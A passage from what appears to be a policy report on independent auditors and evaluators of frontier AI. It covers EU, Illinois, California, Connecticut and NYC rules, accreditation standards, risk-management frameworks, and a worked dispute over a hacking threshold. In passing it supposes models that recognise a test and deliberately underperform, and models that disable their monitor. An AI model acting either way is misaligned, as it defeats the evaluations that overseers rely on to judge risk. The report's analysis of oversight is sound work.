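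The Commission can appoint outside experts to run these tests. These experts must be independent of every AI developer, whereas the Code requires evaluators to be independent only of the developer that hires them. An evaluator that OpenAI pays could therefore test Anthropic's models under the Code but might not qualify to test them for the Commission.

The Act leaves the practical arrangements, including how the Commission chooses experts, to secondary legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that evaluators had reviewed one another's work at a workshop to inform these rules. The Commission's rules on access are still a draft, so developers and experts have no settled procedure to prepare for.

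### The AI Office's proposed scores

The AI Office, which enforces these rules, also has to judge whether the evaluators a developer chose were qualified and independent. It is developing a scoring system with criteria that cover expertise in the risk, skill in evaluation, and freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026 and published a report on the discussion on 21 October.

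The experts were positive overall but raised some concerns and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office described the report as its current view, which could change. At this stage, the scores are not a licence or a register. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the workshop did not cover the scientific panel or the experts the Commission appoints for its own tests.

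The call also shows that the Office chose participants partly for their experience evaluating these models. Some of them may therefore have helped design the system that will later score them. Experienced evaluators know which criteria are realistic, but the Office should also consult people who don't sell evaluations.

Unlike a yes-or-no test, scores can reflect degrees of independence. But if the Office added the scores together, a brilliant virologist who owned shares in the developer might pass. Setting a minimum for each criterion would prevent this. Publishing the minimums would also help the Office check a developer's claim that its search had found nobody qualified.

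### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires independent audits of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. California and New York had already passed laws on frontier developers, but neither state requires independent audits, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

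Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The auditor checks whether they did so and whether their internal controls work. Developers write their own frameworks, so a poor test could satisfy the law if the developer promised nothing better.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the Act. The Act itself limits the audit to one section, which does not include the duty to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. That section does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and in good faith, so an auditor might have to consider whether a phrase like Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" misled the public.

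The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on site. The auditor's report must list the people involved, their conflicts of interest and the methods, and the lead auditor must sign it.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe the type of and reason for each redaction as far as secrecy allows. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider who has read the full findings.

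The Act does not define the "financial interest" that disqualifies an auditor. An auditor that owned shares in the developer would clearly be disqualified. It is less clear whether Accenture would be, since Anthropic pays it to embed evaluators and it is also a major user of Claude Code. The Act also lets people with recent or prospective jobs at the developer work on the audit, as long as the report discloses the conflict.

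Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the Act rules out many specialist evaluators because they have research relationships with developers. This goes too far, because the Act prohibits financial interests, and a nonprofit that studies a model without payment may not have one. They are right that Illinois has no licence, register or disciplinary board for auditors. The law requires "demonstrated competence", but the developer decides whom to hire. (Both of them co-founded an AI assurance company, so they would benefit from a larger market for audits.)

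Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but 0.006% for one that earns $50 billion. The EU could fine the larger company up to $1.5 billion. The Illinois penalties that Levi and colleagues describe apply to developers, so a careless auditor mainly risks damage to its reputation and a lawsuit from its client.

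The law firm Cooley warns developers that regulators could use an audit report to find a company's weaknesses, and that the report could become evidence in court. It advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. An auditor should therefore make sure that lawyers do not withhold documents it needs, and report any gap that remains.

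### California's register of auditors

California's governor signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. From 2029, AB 1405 prohibits unregistered auditors from offering, selling or conducting "covered" audits, which are audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

Evaluators may find it hard to tell whether the law covers their work. It probably covers a review of whether a developer followed the safety framework that SB 53 requires, but not a virology benchmark. The law defines an auditor as someone who assesses an AI system on behalf of a third party, so researchers who test a public chatbot on their own behalf are probably exempt.

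Registration itself is easy. An auditor pays a fee and supplies its contact details, procedures, relevant certificates and a short description of its services, but does not take an exam. The state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The rules of conduct are considerably more demanding:

- An auditor cannot accept a job if a financial, business, employment or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.
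- It cannot audit its own work.
- Nobody on the audit can seek, negotiate or accept employment with the company while they are working on it.
- Nobody can work on the audit if, in the past 12 months, they had a job at the company with material responsibility for its subject.

These rules cover some situations that AEF-1's specific questions miss. If METR's assessment of Anthropic had been a covered audit, the evaluator who was discussing a job there would have had to end the talks or leave the project. An earlier version of AB 1405 would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months afterwards, but under the final version they can start negotiating the day after the work ends. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of these rules.

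The auditor's report must describe anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access. Members of the public can report misconduct to the state's Government Operations Agency, and AB 1405 protects employees of the auditor who do so. The agency can investigate an auditor and remove it from the register after giving it a chance to contest the decision or fix the problem. AB 1405 does not set a fine, so the main risk to an auditor is losing this work.

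### California's voluntary verifiers

Under SB 813, the same agency designates independent verification organisations. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or removing organisations. Applicants must demonstrate competence and propose the benchmarks and methods they would use. Designated organisations must report annually on changes to their funding and governance.

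California's independence test closely resembles the EU Code's but leaves financial dependence out of the main condition. Verifiers can accept payment at market rates as long as it doesn't depend on the result. They must also manage their financial conflicts. An evaluator that earns 60% of its income from one developer might therefore be acceptable in California but not under the Code.

Hiring a verifier is voluntary, so developers need a reason to do it. An early version of the bill would have given them a strong one by having courts presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could prove otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee called this an "immunity shield" and noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

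The enacted law makes an audit relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive. This is better for injured people, who can still argue that the audit was poor. It also reduces the temptation to sell lenient certificates, since a certificate carries less weight in court. But developers now have less reason to use the scheme.

The legislature also dropped a plan for common standards. An earlier version of the bill would have created a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Without these, two designated verifiers could use different tests and reach conclusions that a customer could not compare.

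### Connecticut's pilot and the federal bills

Connecticut had already enacted a smaller scheme in May 2026, as part of a broad law (Hunton, *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*), when Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described California's SB 813 as a first in the nation (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). According to the Connecticut General Assembly's official analysis of the bill (2026), the state's Department of Consumer Protection would run a pilot in which up to five organisations check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. A policy institute would then evaluate the pilot and make recommendations. BABL AI gives the start date as 1 July 2027. Five organisations are too few to show how competition among verifiers affects their honesty, but the pilot could reveal practical problems before California designates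 its own verifiers.

Congress had not passed any of the main federal proposals by 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, compared Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None would override stronger state laws. If a federal law requires equivalent audits and incident reports, Illinois can let developers comply with that law instead of the state's.

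### How accreditation works

An accreditation body decides whether an organisation is competent to do a defined kind of checking. UKAS does this in Britain and ANAB in the United States. The accredited organisation may then test products or certify companies. In ordinary industries, the process works roughly as follows:

1. A laboratory applies and lists the tests it wants the accreditation to cover.
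2. Assessors read its procedures, interview its staff and watch them work.
3. The laboratory fixes any problems and receives accreditation for the listed tests only.
4. The assessors return regularly, and the accreditation body can suspend or withdraw its approval.

Laboratories also take proficiency tests, in which several laboratories measure the same thing and compare results. Accreditation bodies review one another under international agreements so customers abroad can rely on their decisions.

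Three international standards are particularly relevant to AI evaluators because they cover different kinds of work.

| Standard | Who it applies to | What it demands | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Competent staff, valid methods, estimates of uncertainty and checks on the reliability of results | Measuring a model's knowledge of virology |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Organisations that validate or verify claims | Impartiality, sufficient evidence and a final review by someone outside the team | Checking a claim that a model never disabled its monitor |
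| ISO/IEC 42006 | Organisations that certify AI management systems | Auditors who understand AI and enough time for each audit | Checking how a company manages the risks of its AI |

A developer's internal team could qualify for accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 if it managed the pressures on its impartiality, so readers of an accredited laboratory's report would still need to know who employed the testers.

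ISO/IEC 17029 distinguishes verification, which checks whether a claim about the past is true, from validation, which checks whether a claim about future use is plausible. A verifier could use a company's logs to check whether a model disabled its monitor last month. A claim that the model will never do so in a hospital would need validation, and the evidence for it would be much weaker.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI requirements to the general rules for organisations that certify management systems. Under those rules, a certifier that advised a company on its management system must wait at least two years before certifying it. The certificate shows that a company's procedures comply with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, but a company that complies can still build a dangerous model.

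### Should accreditation come early?

Soder and Oueslati want the AI Office to accredit evaluators, because developers would be more willing to share secrets with organisations that meet high standards of competence and integrity. They also argue that compulsory assessments would attract new evaluators and reduce costs, which would help smaller developers that cannot employ their own specialists. The EU already requires annual independent audits of very large online platforms, and it introduced that requirement before a mature auditing industry existed.

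One practical reason to start accrediting auditors soon is that Illinois developers will need them in 2028, whether or not accreditation exists. Without it, each developer will judge its own auditor's competence and may prefer an auditor who asks easy questions.

The main objection is that nobody can accredit good methods before they exist. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* also treats the science as being at an early stage. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature and warned that a register without clear standards would breed distrust. The Chamber represents businesses that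 might have to pay for audits, but the evidence supports its point about standards. Reuel and colleagues found that when several organisations reported the same AI measurement, their scores differed noticeably about half the time.

Early accreditation could also keep poor methods in use. Suppose an accreditation body approves a multiple-choice virology test in 2027. Laboratories train staff to run it, and regulators start to accept the results. A year later, researchers show that models recognise the test and deliberately do badly. A better test exists, but no laboratory is accredited to run it, and developers whose models pass the old one have little reason to pay to switch.

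Malackowski and Malackowski use history to argue for a new profession of AI auditors. They cite Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894, and the Chicago Board of Trade's standard grades for grain. But in their account, a profession forms around a measurement after people find a way to make it. That sequence supports waiting for reliable methods at least as well as it supports early accreditation.

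Accreditation, like professional discipline, could start with conduct, such as keeping complete records and managing conflicts of interest. Assessors could then approve particular tests once several laboratories had run them on the same model and got similar results. Each approval could expire after a year unless the laboratory showed that the test still worked on current models. AB 1405 partly follows this approach. It sets firm rules on independence but requires auditors to use recognised industry standards only where suitable ones exist.

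### What happened with New York City's hiring law

New York City required audits of hiring software before it had settled standards or strong enforcement. Under Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, an employer cannot use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

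The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, though doing so may break other laws.

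In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit may have had no such software, may have interpreted the definition narrowly, or may have ignored the law. Wright and colleagues used the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders could not tell which.

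Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have decided that the law did not apply to them. The Center for Democracy and Technology concludes that the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

Lara Groves, who also led the research for *Going pro?*, and other researchers drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners for a separate study, *Auditing Work* (2024). They found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and software companies. The interviewees also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Accreditation could have helped with that disagreement, but it would not have helped when an employer decided that no audit was necessary.

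In December 2025, New York State's comptroller published a review of New York City's enforcement of its law on automated hiring tools. The city's consumer protection department had relied mainly on complaints, although applicants often can't tell whether software rejected them. It had received only two complaints about the tools in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, operators sent 75% of them to the wrong place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

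Illinois has avoided some of these problems. Its thresholds for computing power and revenue leave developers less room to decide that the law does not apply, and officials will receive a report every year without waiting for a complaint. But officials will still need specialists who can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. The attorney general could ask them to recheck part of a few audits each year, much as the comptroller's staff rechecked the 32 companies.

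## Where do evaluator standards belong in a risk management framework?

From 2028, auditors in Illinois will check whether large developers followed their own safety frameworks, so it matters a lot what those frameworks require when an outside evaluator finds a problem.

### The risk management cycle

Risk management is the routine an organisation uses to find out what could go wrong, decide how much risk to accept, and reduce the rest. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), a general guideline better known as ISO 31000, sets out the usual steps. A developer worried about computer crime might follow them like this:

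1. Set the scope and criteria. The developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete half of a set of 40 difficult hacking tasks.
2. Identify the risks. Staff list the ways criminals could use the model, such as breaking into hospital networks.
3. Analyse the risks. Testers run the 40 tasks and estimate how much the model would help a criminal.
4. Evaluate the results. The developer compares the score with its threshold.
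5. Treat the risks. If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, limits who can use the model, or cancels the release.
6. Monitor and report. Staff watch for misuse after the release, record what they find, and repeat the earlier steps when something changes.

An outside evaluator's finding usually enters at the third step, although an evaluator may also notice a risk that nobody listed or show that a safeguard doesn't work. The finding should then affect the fourth step, where the developer decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. This is mostly a question of fact, so the developer should give a lot of weight to an evaluator with better evidence. But how much risk to accept depends partly on the model's benefits and on what the public will tolerate, and skill at testing gives an evaluator no special authority on either.

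Any organisation can use ISO 31000, but ISO notes that it is not suitable for certification. A developer can therefore say it follows the guideline without an auditor certifying the claim.

### Fitting conduct rules into NIST's framework

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the system's context, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers the organisation's response to the risks. Evaluators' conduct rules seem to fit this structure, with one group under each function. The table compares that arrangement with the outcomes in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023).

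| Conduct rule | Obvious function | What NIST includes there | Related material elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence and reporting lines | Govern | Clear roles and lines of communication; executives take responsibility for decisions about risk | Independent assessors appear under Measure |
| Scope | Map | Intended uses, types of user and the system's limits | Measure asks for a record of risks that nobody will measure |
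| Method | Measure | Records of test sets and metrics, and of how far results generalise | Experimental design appears under Map |
| Response to findings | Manage | A decision on whether to proceed, and documented responses to serious risks | Feedback from outsiders appears under Govern |

The arrangement works as a rough guide, but it obscures weaknesses in the text. For example, NIST asks organisations to involve internal experts from outside the development team "and/or independent assessors", so a company can comply using only its own staff.

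The playbook that accompanies the framework is more specific about internal teams. NIST suggests managing testing separately from development and adopting policies to prevent conflicts of interest. In the playbook's *Measure* chapter, it also suggests checking whether testers have enough independence and resources. This would help evaluators employed by the developer, but a company is free to ignore it.

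The other weakness is that none of the framework's four functions requires a written reply to an outside assessor. Under the *Manage* function, NIST suggests that organisations use test results when they decide how to treat a risk, and record any risk that remains. Accepting the risk is a permitted response, so an executive could read an evaluator's warning, accept the risk, file a note and still be following the framework. NIST also wants development teams to use "adjudicated feedback" from relevant people, which implies that someone decides which feedback is right, but it doesn't specify who. NIST is revising the framework, so it could add a requirement to reply in writing.

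### ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU Code

Organisations can be certified to the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, but not to ISO 31000. Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023), the Australian edition, lists risk assessment, risk treatment, internal audit, management review and corrective action in its contents. The four-part arrangement fits these clauses reasonably well, except that the rules on independence again appear alongside the checking. According to the *AI Audit Checklist* from ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, internal auditors must be objective and impartial and report to the relevant managers.

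The standard's strictest duty to respond is corrective action, which applies when a company fails to meet a requirement. If a developer skipped a hacking test that its own procedures required, it would have to fix the failure and deal with the cause. The duty would not apply if an outside evaluator got a higher score on the same test, because the developer would still have met its requirements. A developer could change that by adding a requirement to its procedures to answer outside findings within ten days. Ignoring a finding would then be a failure to meet a requirement, which a certifier could discover.

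The EU Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to identify and analyse systemic risks, decide whether those risks are acceptable, and proceed only if they are. Outside evaluation is part of the analysis. The developer must then send the AI Office a report on the model that includes any available reports from outside evaluators and explains whether and how their input affected the decision to proceed.

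A developer would therefore find it hard to hide a disagreement from the AI Office. But the explanation goes to the regulator, so the evaluator may never see it or get to point out mistakes. The Code also does not require the developer to hold back a model just because an evaluator disputes the developer's conclusion.

### What developers want from outside assessors

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, says outside assessors can confirm a developer's work, test the model by independent methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. All three functions can help when the developer measures what a model can do and when it checks whether the safeguards are good enough.

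| Function | Measuring capabilities | Checking safeguards | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Check whether questions about laboratory work cover the hardest steps in making a biological weapon | Check whether the evidence shows that safety training reduces harmful answers enough | A review of documents can miss faults that appear only when the test runs |
| Test independently | Run the assessor's own tasks, as METR does for AI research | Try to get past the safeguards as an attacker would | Methods vary in quality, and few people have the necessary skills |
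| Add expertise | Help the developer design a biology test | Help the developer judge whether an attack would work in practice | The work is mainly for the developer's own use |

Only the first two functions give the public a second opinion. A biologist who helps a developer write better questions may improve safety considerably, but she has not checked the developer's conclusion. When a system card mentions outside experts, readers should find out which of these functions the experts served.

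The Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, while a model close to one might also need independent tests. This is a sensible way to use scarce specialists, but the developer normally uses its own tests to judge how close the model is. If a faulty test gives too low a score, the developer will underestimate the danger and may also order less of the outside testing that could reveal the mistake.

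The Forum describes practices its members follow or are considering, and does not present them as a standard. It wants outside findings to inform developers' decisions, but does not say what should happen when an assessor and a developer disagree.

### What companies promise in their own frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%, so developers could promise considerably more without inventing new practices.

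OpenAI scored 25% for replication of its evaluations by third parties. In its April 2025 framework, it promised independent outside evaluation only if it thought a release warranted deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". Stelling and colleagues found similar discretion in most of the frameworks. Companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and often left it unclear who would make the final decision. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

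The criteria came from a model framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the scoring study. Another team might have weighted the criteria differently. The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. For example, OpenAI now has four embedded assessors, more than its April 2025 framework promised. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement without breaking its framework.

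Companies also revise these documents. Anthropic published a new version of its framework in February 2026, so its 34% applies to an older version. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened companies' commitments without a clear justification. They recommend that companies publish a log of changes and the reasons for them, which would help outsiders tell a sensible update from a broken commitment.

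### When an evaluator disputes a threshold

Suppose the developer with the hacking threshold plans to release a model in 15 working days. Its own testers allowed $50 of computing per task, and the model completed 17 of the 40 tasks, or 43%. An outside evaluator allowed $500 per task, and the model completed 23, or 58%.

The threshold is 50%, but the framework doesn't specify a budget. The evaluator argues that a criminal gang would readily spend $500 to break into a company. The developer replies that it chose the threshold with a $50 budget in mind. Each score also has a margin of error of about 15 points, so chance could have put either score on the wrong side of the threshold.

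If the framework has no rule for disputes, the evaluator sends its results to a contact on the safety team. The contact believes $50 is the right budget and doesn't pass the objection on to the board. The developer releases the model on schedule with its ordinary safeguards. Its system card gives the score of 43% and mentions that an outside evaluator also tested the model. If its contract allows, the evaluator publishes the higher score a month later, but by then criminals may already be using the model.

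The developer has not clearly violated its own framework, so an auditor checking compliance would have little to report. California's fine of up to $1 million for large developers that violate their own frameworks would not clearly apply either.

Now suppose the framework requires a written response and a pause whenever an outside evaluator presents evidence that a model has crossed a threshold. The dispute might then go like this:

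| Working day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The evaluator sends the developer a notice that names the threshold and includes the evidence. The developer suspends the release and any wider use of the model by its staff. |
| 4 | An executive from outside the product team replies in writing. The executive accepts the evaluator's score but rejects the $500 budget, and explains why. |
| 6 | Two security specialists, chosen jointly, estimate that a typical attacker would spend about $300 per task. Both sides agree to use this figure before anyone runs another test. |
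| 11 | The developer finishes a new test with 80 fresh tasks while the evaluator watches. The model completes 50, or 63%, with a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 73%. |
| 12 | The developer accepts that the model has crossed the threshold and begins work on stronger safeguards. |

If the model had completed only 30 of the 80 tasks, the developer could still have released it on the original date, because the dispute took 12 of the 15 working days. A false alarm delays a release much more when the evaluator gets access only two days beforehand. A developer that wants to avoid delays therefore has good reason to invite evaluators early.

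The pause needs a time limit, perhaps 20 working days, so that a mistaken or hostile evaluator cannot block a release indefinitely. If the evaluator and developer still disagree when it expires, the board's safety committee could decide, and the developer could publish the objection alongside its reply. If evaluators objected to one release in five and every pause lasted the full 20 days, the average delay would be four working days per release.

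The pause should also let developers test and repair the model. A ban on all internal use would have prevented the new test on the 80 tasks.

More seriously, the rule would make objections burdensome for the developer, giving it another reason to pick a lenient evaluator. The rule would therefore work best if someone else chose the evaluator.

The developer could also have avoided this dispute by asking an outsider to review its threshold months earlier. The Frontier Model Forum notes that reviews of methods are most useful while the developer can still change the design. A reviewer would probably have asked what budget the 50% applied to. But early review cannot prevent every dispute, because the evidence that a developer has crossed even a carefully defined threshold can be ambiguous, as it was when METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold.

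### Company framework, professional standard or law?

| Where to put the rules | What it does well | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's framework | Sets exact thresholds and names the people who must respond; can change quickly | The company can weaken the rules or interpret them in its own favour |
| A separate professional standard that frameworks cite | Gives evaluators the same rules at every company, so readers can compare their work | Has no force over a company that doesn't adopt it |
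| Law | Applies to unwilling companies and can impose penalties | Is slow to change, and may give one agency too much power |

Company frameworks are the best place for details that may need to change several times a year, such as the computing budget for a hacking test. But they are a poor place for rules about evaluators' independence, because an evaluator that works with four developers could face four definitions of a conflict of interest, each written by a company it is assessing.

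A professional standard would solve that problem. AEF-1 already sets common operating conditions for evaluators, but it does not cover how developers should handle the findings. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), still an outline, would cover both, with guidance on assessors' independence and resources and on how organisations should respond to assessments and follow them up.

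The outline is a long way from being an international standard. NIST plans to expand it into a full draft and submit that to the committee that represents the United States in ISO's work on AI. If the committee and its international counterpart take up the proposal, NIST will have no more influence over the result than any other contributor. NIST avoided detailed instructions on methods because the methods are changing quickly. Rules about independence and replies should stay useful for longer.

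In its comments on the outline, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI. It argued that risks are much easier to specify for software that looks for pneumonia in X-rays than for a model that can attempt almost anything. This is a good argument for different methods. But the Forum also recommended basing the guidance on its own reports, in which developers decide when outsiders test a model and how deeply. A standard that adopted this arrangement would leave evaluators as dependent on developers as they are now.

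Only law can bind a developer that refuses to adopt a standard, but a government can concentrate too much power in one place. An executive order from June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which American agencies test the hacking abilities of AI models before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

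The Federation proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't rely on money from AI developers, but they do rely on government contracts, so they might hesitate to contradict the agencies that fund them. The proposal would be stronger if a centre could report a disagreement to Congress.

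The three options work best together. A professional standard can set the rules for evaluators' conduct, and each company can cite that standard in its framework and add the thresholds, budgets and names. The law can then require every large developer to have such a framework and to respond in writing to outside findings. California and Illinois already require the frameworks, so their legislatures would mainly need to add the duty to respond.

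Legislators should be more cautious about a compulsory pause, because they would have to define which evaluators could trigger one and on what evidence. Companies could try out pauses in their own frameworks first. A written reply is much less burdensome, since it takes a few days of staff time and delays nothing. In the hacking case, requiring one would have made the developer defend its $50 budget before the release and given the board a document to question.
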